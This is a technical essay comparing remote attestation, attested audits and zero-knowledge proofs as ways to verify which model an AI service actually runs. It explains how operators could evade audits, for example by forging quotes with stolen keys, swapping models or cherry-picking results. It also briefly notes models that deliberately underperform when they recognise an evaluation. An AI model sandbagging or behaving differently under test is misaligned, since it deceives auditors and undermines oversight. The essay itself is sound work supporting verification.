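The relays may also make it harder to secretly substitute a different model. An operator could hide a substitution by recognising an auditor and sending that auditor's requests to the advertised model. Because a relay hides who sent a request, the operator would have to recognise test prompts by their content, which only software whose hash is in the log is allowed to read. Auditors could therefore put more confidence in outside tests of these services, even without a hash of the weights.

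### How far Tinfoil's promise goes

Tinfoil's model servers accept only the weights listed in their published configuration files, and outsiders can reproduce the operating system image byte for byte.

When a customer uses Tinfoil's API, however, the client software checks a router instead of checking the model's server directly. The router runs in its own CVM and forwards each request to a model's server. Its program contains a fixed list that assigns every model to a public code repository. Before using a server, the router looks up the latest release in that model's repository, gets the expected measurement from the public log and compares it with the server's quote.

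The router's own measurement therefore fixes the repository but not the root hash. If Tinfoil published a new release with different weights, the router would accept it and the customer's check of the router would still succeed. The change would be public, but a customer who cares about the exact weights has to do more:

1. Verify the router.
2. Over that connection, download its list of current servers, which includes the release and expected measurement for each model.
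3. Look up that release's configuration file and compare its root hash with a trusted one.
4. Read the header on each answer, which names the server that produced it, and check that the server is on the list.

Customers usually can't check the model's server themselves, because it restricts incoming connections. They rely on the router, which accepts quotes from both AMD and Intel processors. Tinfoil's ordinary back-end software supplies the server addresses. An operator with a stolen Intel key could add the address of an unprotected server and forge its quote, and the router would forward prompts to it. So the owner of the hardware matters here too, but Tinfoil's description of its architecture doesn't name one. Tinfoil gives the strongest evidence about weights of any service in the table, but much less evidence about its machines than Apple does.

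### Azure, Phala and Cohere

The Microsoft Azure service described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* falls between these approaches because its attestation policy names an approved version of the model. This is more specific than attesting only to code. But Microsoft assigns the version name, so an outsider can connect it to particular weights only if Microsoft publishes the weights' hash or an independent auditor has recorded it.

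The evidence from Phala's own AI service doesn't generally prove where the model weights came from, and Phala acknowledges this. Its container software, dstack, could also include the root hash of a weights disk in the evidence, so customers of other dstack services should ask whether the operator has added one. If the service runs on Intel servers, they should also consider that researchers have demonstrated forged attestation quotes against dstack.

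Cohere, a model developer, already sells attested inference for its own models. Its *Security Model* lists the parties that could normally read a customer's data, including the cloud provider, the model provider and Cohere itself as the service's operator. Cohere starts from the question of who can see the data, as Apple, Google and Meta do.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Ansari found in 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers attested inference through its model API. *Confidential Inference Systems*, which Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025, is a design document. It cites demonstrations by other organisations on Amazon's cloud and on H100 GPUs but describes no deployment at Anthropic. There seems to be no public evidence that any production service follows the design.

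If a service followed the design exactly, its attestation wouldn't identify the model. The protected program is a general loader that receives encrypted weights after it starts, so its launch measurement would be the same for every model. The same program can therefore serve many models without frequent changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want every party to be able to inspect the program, so it can't contain any of the model owner's secrets.

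A hash of the weights would be compatible with both aims, because the loader could compute it at startup without being tied to one model. The design probably leaves out the hash because it is meant to provide confidentiality, not to prove the model's identity.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay written a month after Google's launch, gives about a 70% chance that both companies will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It predicts that their motives will be to keep prompts out of reach of the provider and of subpoenas, and to protect the weights from theft. A service built for those reasons would probably, like Apple's, attest to the code but not the weights.

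## Does an attested hash show that the running model is the one that was audited?

An attested hash can show that the running model is the one that was audited only if the verifier also has good evidence that the audit covered weights with the same hash. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show how the software in it behaves. Sadeghi and Stüble raised this objection in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* in 2004, when attestation was new to PCs. They argued that whoever asks for attestation rarely cares about a machine's exact configuration and instead wants to know whether it has some property, such as keeping its programs strictly separate. They called judging the trustworthiness of a whole platform "very difficult, if not impossible".

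In property-based attestation, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies its properties. The proposal responded less to dishonest operators than to two other risks: a media company might accept only a few well-known configurations and so shut out Linux users, or a security patch might change the hashes and lock people out of their own data.

Customers of an AI service want to know how the model behaves, but the attestation evidence only identifies it, with a 32-byte hash. If the weights are public, anyone can download the file and test it. If they are secret, customers learn only that, as Imamura puts it, "something with this digest is running". An outside audit doesn't necessarily solve this. An auditor who tests the model through the developer's API never has the file, so they can only publish the hash the developer gives them. A dishonest developer could answer the auditor's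 prompts with one model and supply the hash of another.

### Certifying the audit itself

The remedy is to run the audit inside a TEE as well. Imamura's design uses two kinds of certificate. An attestable build, an idea Imamura takes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, certifies which program came from which source code. An attestable audit certifies how source code or a set of weights performed in a test. Each certificate contains a short list and a quote whose data field holds the hash of that list.

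| Item in the list | Build certificate | Audit certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Source code or weights | Hash | Hash |
| Build settings | Hash | Hash, if there was a build |
| Finished program | Measurement | |
| Test settings | | In full |
| Private supporting material, such as a formal proof | | Hash |
| Results | | In full |

The build certificate is for closed-source software. A measured program compiles the secret source code inside a TEE and certifies the measurement of the resulting binary. A verifier who finds that measurement on a running server then knows which source code that software was built from, and can look for an audit certificate with the same source hash. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't have to be reproducible.

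Weights don't need compiling. For a secret model behind open-source server software, the audit certificate is enough:

1. The developer loads the weights into a CVM with a protected GPU. The audit program there hashes them and runs the tests. Imamura's example is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains hidden instructions.
2. The program lists the weight hash, the test settings and the scores, and puts a hash of the list in the data field of a quote.
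3. A customer checks the quote's signature and rebuilds the audit program from its public source to confirm the measurement. The customer also hashes the list and compares the result with the data field.
4. The customer attests the machine that serves the model, whose measured software reports the hash of the weights it loaded.
5. The customer compares the two weight hashes. If they match, the serving machine loaded the same weights that earned those scores.

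The customer never sees the weights, and an audit program that anyone can inspect replaces Sadeghi and Stüble's trusted third party. But the program may need to record both a dm-verity root hash and a plain SHA-256 hash, because servers differ in which one they report.

Imamura has built only a small part of this. The prototype runs inside Intel SGX, where it checks a Python script's syntax and uses Bandit to look for security flaws. It produces a valid quote that commits to the script's hash and the findings. It doesn't use an AI model or a GPU, and it covers issuing a certificate but not matching one to a running server.

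### Benchmarks in a TEE

*Attestable Audits* tested the idea on a language model in 2025. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights reduced to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model outside an enclave, and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

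| | 4-bit, in an enclave | 4-bit, no enclave | 16-bit, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for the CPU without an enclave. At the paper's prices, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from doing the arithmetic on a CPU, which a GPU with a confidential mode makes unnecessary.

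Whether a company would put secret weights into such a system is a harder question. In a 2024 trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used the old public model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the British government's secret tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files, computing and returning the result took only 71 seconds.

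*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, loaded into an Intel TDX machine with an H100 on Google Cloud. AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI, tested the model with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own set of prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

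This is good evidence that the method can protect both sides' secrets in practice, but weaker evidence about the model's identity. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's inference code, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report. Someone who doubts Google's claim about a model would therefore still be relying on Google. The paper also doesn't describe a published weight hash that customers could compare with the machines that serve Gemini.

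### Looking inside the model

Some audits need access to more than a model's answers to prompts. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that testing from outside can't reliably detect suppressed capabilities, or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove. An auditor can look for these in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Developers are reluctant to allow this because the activations could reveal trade secrets.

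Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested whether an auditor could do such work inside TEEs. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that confidential mode slowed this down by 33% to 38%. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

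| Setup | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| CUDA graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA graphs off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

The times seem to come from a second model that the post doesn't name, since it lists GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately. If so, GLM-5.1 accounts for the lower end of the range.

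The hooks themselves add very little overhead. But a CUDA graph replays recorded GPU commands without running the code in the hooks, so vllm-lens has to turn graphs off, and confidential mode then delays every command. Turning graphs off made the model about three and a half times slower even without confidential mode, so the tool slows the model more than the encryption does. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping graphs on for the layers that have no hooks. An auditor who runs a test once can probably accept either delay.

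The test leaves open how much data an auditor should be allowed to export. Someone who could export unlimited activations might learn a good deal about the secret model, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors the data that leaves the TEE. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar control. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but says the auditing layer still needs to be built and tested.

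### Which audits does the developer disclose?

A developer can run many audits and show customers only the good results. Suppose a model passes a test 5% of the time because its answers vary at random. A developer who runs the test 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one pass, and the certificate for a passing run will be valid. Imamura recommends that verifiers decide in advance which audit settings they require, instead of accepting whatever certificates a developer presents. Those settings should include the seed that determines the random choices.

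A fixed seed doesn't prevent a developer from testing many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, in which one lab tested 27 private variants and published the best. If the lab serves the winning variant, the hashes match and the score is real but partly due to luck. A public log that recorded every audit before its result was known would reveal the number of attempts. The developer must also have no copy of the questions, or it could test versions outside the TEE, where the attempts wouldn't be logged.

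### Faults in the audit program

A certificate shows that a particular audit program produced a result, but not that the program is correct. Imamura therefore counts the audit tools as part of the trusted computing base. Even a small fault in these tools could matter. *Attestable Audits* describes a certificate that covers the model, the test and the result, but its pseudocode for the audit signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A program written that way would let a developer publish any score beside a valid signature.

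Even a correct program contains choices that affect the score. The 4-bit Llama model got 51.4% on the multiple-choice questions, or 57.4% excluding answers that the program couldn't read. A verifier who compares two certified scores needs to know that both programs handled such answers the same way.

If the audit's questions are private, the customer has a hash of the weights, a hash of the test and a score, but can't tell whether the test was any good, so someone has to vouch for it. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) combines a TEE's signed statements about a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness with certificates from outside parties, such as the publisher of a dataset. With both approaches, the customer still has to trust a person or an organisation about the quality of the test.

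### The same weights under different settings

The same weights can behave differently in the audit and in the service if the system prompt or the amount of randomness in the answers differs. *Attestable Audits* used low randomness throughout and skipped any prompt that was too long for its settings. A service that ran the audited weights with a different system prompt and longer conversations would still report the same weight hash.

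The customer therefore has to compare the settings too. Imamura's audit certificate lists the test settings in full but doesn't force the server to use them. The server's own evidence has to cover the settings it runs with, as the Azure policy in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* does for the system prompt. Requiring an exact match is impractical for a service whose customers write their own system prompts. For such a service, an audit that tried many prompts would be more informative than one that used a single fixed prompt.

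A developer may also want to audit a quantized copy and serve the full model. *Attestable Audits* treats the copy as a valid approximation and allows this, using a certificate that links the two hashes. But the certificate proves only that one file came from the other. In the paper's tests, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit one on multiple-choice questions, partly because of other differences in the setup. Now that GPUs have TEEs, developers can take the safer option of auditing the exact file that customers will use.

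Comparing settings does not help if the model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. *Attestable Audits* mentions models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Their weight hashes would still match those of the audited models, which is one reason to examine activations as well as answers.

### Certificates that outlive the hardware's security

An audit certificate doesn't need a nonce, because it records a finished computation and many customers can reuse it. But customers can trust it only as much as they trust the hardware that signed it. If researchers find a flaw in that hardware and the manufacturer revokes the affected firmware version, the certificate stops verifying. The developer then has to run the audit again on a repaired machine, and an auditor who keeps the questions secret has to supply them again.

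A dishonest developer can use one forged certificate to deceive every customer. With a key stolen from a single Intel server, the developer could certify the true hash of its weights alongside an invented score. It could then serve those same weights from a well-guarded cloud data centre, and every check would pass. The machine that runs the audit therefore needs as much physical protection as the machines that serve the model. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company.

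*Attestable Audits* suggests repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers. A verifier could then require matching results from all of them, so a forger would have to break every one. But this weakens secrecy, because a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights or the audit questions.

### What the auditor and the developer gain

Without a TEE, either the evaluator must risk giving the developer the test prompts or the developer must risk giving the evaluator the weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Auditors have good reason to keep their prompts private. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. A secret test can be reused on the next model, and questions about biological weapons may be too dangerous to share.

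The developer keeps its weights and can show customers a score it didn't write itself. It also gets some protection from its own mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version after an audit. In return, it has to let outsiders approve the code that runs on its model. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

McCann-Sayles and Verma say another benefit is that auditors know they are testing "the correct weights". That is true only if someone compares the hash with the one from the production servers, because a developer could bring a better-behaved model to the audit. Apple, Google and Meta don't promise evidence of specific weights in their own services, so an auditor couldn't make this comparison for their models today. It would still be worth recording the hash during the audit, since the auditor could make the comparison later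 if the service began to attest to its weights.

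## How does attestation compare with a cryptographic proof of inference?

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that one answer came from one set of weights, and an operator can't forge it by opening the server. It requires far more computing than attestation. The best systems of 2026 need roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing for the proof as for the inference, whereas confidential mode usually adds a few percent of overhead on a single server.

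A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For a language model, the statement is

answer = F(weights, prompt, seed)

where F is the model's arithmetic and the seed fixes the random choices between possible words. In the pattern that Allen and colleagues describe, it works like this:

1. The operator publishes a weight commitment.
2. The designers of the system write F as equations between whole numbers, with lookup tables for steps that equations handle badly.
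3. The operator runs the model, then produces a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy every equation for this prompt and this answer.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This takes much less work than running the model and doesn't require the weights.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product with a random test called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose A holds numbers computed from the prompt, B holds weights, and the operator claims that their product is C. Semicolons separate the rows:

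A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry of C should be 50. To test the claim, the verifier picks a random vector, say *r* = (3, 5), and computes both sides of A(B*r*) = C*r*:

- B*r* is (45, 61), so A(B*r*) is (167, 379).
- C*r* is (167, 384).

The results differ, so the claim is false. The test saves no work on matrices this small, but multiplying two 5,000 by 5,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while checking the product takes only 75 million. If the verifier picks each number in *r* at random from 2 billion possibilities and does the arithmetic modulo a prime of about that size, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

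The operator must not learn *r* before committing to C. An operator who knew *r* would be (3, 5) could change the bottom row of C to (48, 47), which also gives 379. Because no verifier is present in practice to pick *r*, the operator's software derives it by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so changing C also changes *r*.

### Leaving the weights with the operator

This test still requires B, which holds the weights. Proof systems avoid that with a method called sumcheck. Multiplying the product by random vectors on the left and right reduces the claim about C to a claim about one sum, which has 4,096 terms if the matrices are 4,096 wide. In each round, the operator sends a few numbers, and a new random choice then halves the number of terms. After 12 rounds, the claim depends on only one number per matrix, a random weighted sum of all its entries.

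The operator supplies that number for the weights and must show that it matches the commitment. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does this with an error-correcting code. The code doubles the length of each column of weights, so that two different columns have encodings that differ in at least half of their positions. The commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over the encodings. The verifier checks 153 randomly chosen positions, which is enough because changing even one weight changes a large part of an encoding.

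Sable does its arithmetic modulo the prime 2,130,706,433 because numbers of that size are fast on a GPU. An equation can hold modulo this prime but be false for ordinary whole numbers, which would allow fraud, so Solberg adds limits on the size of every intermediate value. The method for checking lookups in Sable's tables also counts modulo this prime, so a false entry that appeared exactly 2,130,706,433 times would count as zero. Proving 4,096 tokens takes about 108 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into 103 batches, each too small for that to happen.

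### The largest models proved so far

In 2024, zkLLM was the state of the art, taking 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Two systems published in November 2026 have overtaken it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, tested the other system, Sable, on three Qwen models.

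| | FlashProve | Sable, dense model | Sable, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Parameters | 401 billion, 16 billion used per token | 32.5 billion | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving time | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens |
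| Size of proof | 18.8 MB per request | 141 MB | 111 MB |
| Time to verify | About 17 s on 24 CPU threads | 19 s on one CPU core | 20 s on one CPU core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | No |

According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, once per model, and one commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Solberg puts Sable's overhead for the dense model at 41 to 50 times, relative to Sable's own serving software. Relative to a faster 8-bit version of the same model, the overhead is about 90 times.

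By these figures, zero-knowledge proofs now slow inference by less than two orders of magnitude, which is less than commonly assumed. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, for example, argues for TEEs partly on the grounds that these proofs slow inference by "several orders of magnitude".

FlashProve and Sable proofs cover different parts of inference. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the operator cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still verifies. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and the sampling. The sampling seed comes partly from a nonce that the customer supplies, so the operator can't generate several answers and deliver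 the one it prefers.

Sable's proofs reveal some sums computed from the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models for now. Sequence length limits both systems. Anthropic's published tests used 1,024 tokens, and Sable handled 16,384 in 398 seconds but ran out of GPU memory at 32,768.

Both teams have released their code, so other people can repeat the measurements. Some published speeds deserve less confidence. *NanoZK* (2026) labels several of its GPU times as projections, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the startup Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results. Special-purpose chips might make proofs faster still, but there is little evidence for this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 hardware accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs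 and found that only three had been tried on machine learning, all on convolutional networks of the kind used for image recognition.

### The loss from whole-number arithmetic

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order varies between GPUs and even between runs. This can change which token the model picks, which can change the tokens after it. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by replacing the model with a whole-number version in which every rounding step has one correct result.

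The replacement is a slightly different model. Solberg compared it with the original 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B:

| | 16-bit original | Ordinary 8-bit version | Sable's whole-number version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same likeliest next token as the original | | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

FlashProve's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Using more precise numbers in Sable's attention layers would recover about a third of the loss in how well the model predicts text, but Solberg estimates that proving would take 30% to 68% longer.

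The operator has to serve customers the whole-number version of the model, or the answers won't match the proofs. An auditor should also test that version and record the proof system's own commitment, which won't match a dm-verity root hash.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove floating-point inference without altering it, and reports proofs for unmodified serving software with random sampling and hidden system prompts. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, whereas Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove inference for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is about 50 times larger. The argument that Song's proofs reveal nothing is also incomplete.

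### Row by row

| | Remote attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence binds | The state of a machine at one moment | One computation, from prompt to answer |
| Whom the verifier trusts | Chip makers, their firmware, the measured software and whoever guards the server | The designers of the proof system and the authors of the checking program |
| If that trust is misplaced | One stolen key can sign false evidence for a whole fleet | Anyone who finds the flaw can forge proofs for any model, without special hardware |
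| Extra computing | A few percent on one server | About 40 to 95 times the inference |
| Secrecy of the weights | Protected from the host, if the hardware holds | Protected from the verifier, if the system is zero-knowledge |
| Secrecy of the prompt | Can be hidden from the operator | The operator reads it |
| An operator who owns the hardware | Can forge quotes on current Intel servers | Gains nothing from owning it |
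| Answers without evidence | Could come from any model | Could come from any model |

A proof has no signing key to steal. Its security depends on hash functions and on the random checks, and Solberg calculates that a false claim has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing a check. Changing the weights in GPU memory wouldn't help a cheat either, because the altered computation wouldn't satisfy the equations.

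Errors in the software are a more realistic worry. When Solberg removed one of the size limits from a test version of Sable, a forged proof passed. Anthropic's team stated and proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a second verifier in Lean as a reference. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. People still have to compare them by hand.

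A flaw in a proof system is easier to repair than a flaw in a chip, because the verifier only has to update a program. Old proofs become doubtful when a flaw is found, as old attestation quotes do. But an operator that has kept the prompt and the seed can prove the same answer again with the repaired version, whereas a machine can't attest to a past state.

A proof, like an attestation quote, is no evidence about answers given without one. A customer can refuse any answer that lacks a proof, but would have to wait a minute and a half or more for each proof. A commitment to secret weights, like an attested hash, shows only that the model hasn't changed, unless an auditor has recorded the commitment.

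### The price of one 1,000-token answer

Suppose a customer sends a 3,096-token prompt to Qwen2.5-32B and gets a 1,000-token answer, 4,096 tokens in total. The GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg uses, and serves 32 such requests at a time. Scaling Solberg's measurements gives about 3.25 seconds of GPU time per request, or 0.23 cents before adding the cost of any evidence. For attestation, assume confidential mode reduces throughput by 7%, near the top of the range for one GPU with well-tuned software.

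| | Attestation | Sable proof | FlashProve proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt and answer | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Extra GPU time | 0.25 s | 92.5 s | 9.3 s |
| Extra cost | 0.02 cents | 6.4 cents | 0.65 cents |
| Evidence to download | A few kilobytes | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |

FlashProve's column isn't directly comparable because it covers a different model and a request a quarter as long. It also assumes that an H100 costs the same $2.50 and that the setting for checking whole replies costs no more than the default. The 9.3 seconds is one request's share of the batch's proving time, so the customer would wait nearly four minutes for the proof.

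In this example, the Sable proof takes about 28 times as long as the inference, less than the 41 to 50 times that Solberg reports. The serving software takes longer to write a token than to read one, but both take about the same time to prove, so the ratio of proving time to inference time is lower when the answer is long.

At a million such answers a day, the operator would need about 38 GPUs to run the model, plus 3 more for attestation or 1,070 more to prove every answer cryptographically.

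### Using a TEE to produce a proof

Attestation can also produce evidence about a single computation. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, treat a TEE as a substitute for the mathematics of a zero-knowledge proof. In the general form set out by Imamura, an open-source program inside the TEE checks whether a relation φ(*x*, *w*) holds between public data *x* and private data *w*. If it does, the program puts a commitment to that statement in the data field of a quote. The verifier learns that a suitable *w* exists without learning *w* itself.

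For inference, *x* would contain the weight hash, the prompt, the settings and the answer, and *w* would be the weights. The program hashes the weights, runs the model on the prompt and requests the quote only if the resulting hash and answer match those in *x*. The signed answers in Duddu and He's design are close to this, but they reuse a weight hash computed at startup.

This evidence has the form of a proof but the overhead of attestation. Russinovich and colleagues note that it is often easier to use with existing code, so an operator could keep its floating-point model. It can also protect the operator's secrets on a rented machine, where an ordinary prover would have to handle the weights unprotected. They acknowledge that relying on hardware may be unacceptable for some applications. An AI company that runs its own servers is a clear example, because if it can forge a quote, it can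 also forge one of these proofs.

### Attesting every answer and proving a few

An operator could attest every answer and prove only a random sample. No published system seems to do this for language models, but all the parts exist:

1. Measured software in the CVM signs a hash of each prompt, seed and answer.
2. At the end of the day, the operator publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the signed hashes.
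3. The verifier then chooses 1% of the answers at random.
4. The operator has to prove each chosen answer by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

The verifier must choose which answers to sample after the operator publishes the root. Otherwise, the operator could run the right model only for the sampled answers. For a million answers a day like the one above, proving only the sample would take about 11 GPUs instead of 1,070.

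If the operator used a cheaper model for 1,000 of the million answers, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one. This holds even if the operator forged every quote, so the sample removes much of the benefit of a physical attack. The sample gives little protection against a targeted change. An operator who altered one customer's answer would have a 99% chance of escaping detection, and the customer would be relying on attestation alone for that answer.

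The scheme has two other drawbacks. Every answer has to come from the whole-number model, because the operator doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. The operator also has to store the prompts until the verifier has chosen which answers it wants proved, and customers may dislike that. Running the prover inside a CVM would at least keep the stored prompts from the operator's staff.

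The published design closest to the scheme just described is probably *VeriLLM* (2025), though it doesn't use a TEE. Its servers commit to the model's intermediate results, a random function selects some positions, and other participants rerun those parts. They use a zero-knowledge proof only if a dispute requires it. Rerunning the selected parts takes little compute, but whoever does it needs the weights.

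Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider the overhead of full proofs prohibitive, so in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* they look for a kind of proof with less overhead. Allen and colleagues describe protocols of this type in which the operator commits to the weights and to every intermediate value. The verifier then picks one output at random and follows a path back through the layers, checking the arithmetic along it. This adds only milliseconds and can expose an operator who ran another model, but nobody has yet shown how to make it secure against one who invents the intermediate values.

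### Which one to ask for

The case for attestation is mainly practical. It works with current models and long prompts, adds little delay, and can hide prompts from the operator. It can also cover the software around the model. MIRI gives the example of a rule that every request must pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logs. A cryptographic proof of the model's arithmetic wouldn't show that any of these had run.

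The case for cryptographic proofs is strongest when the verifier distrusts the operator and the operator owns the data centre. Without a proof, a regulator checking an AI company's own data centre would need inspectors, seals or a cloud company willing to vouch for the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants thought proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods, and that developers have their own reason to want this, because it would help defend against insiders who tamper with a deployed model.

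Allen and colleagues find proofs most compelling when a model's output triggers something expensive. They cite Qiro, a lending platform that gives investors proofs of its credit-risk scores. A six-cent proof adds very little to the cost of a loan, but it would make a chatbot answer that costs a quarter of a cent to produce almost thirty times as expensive.
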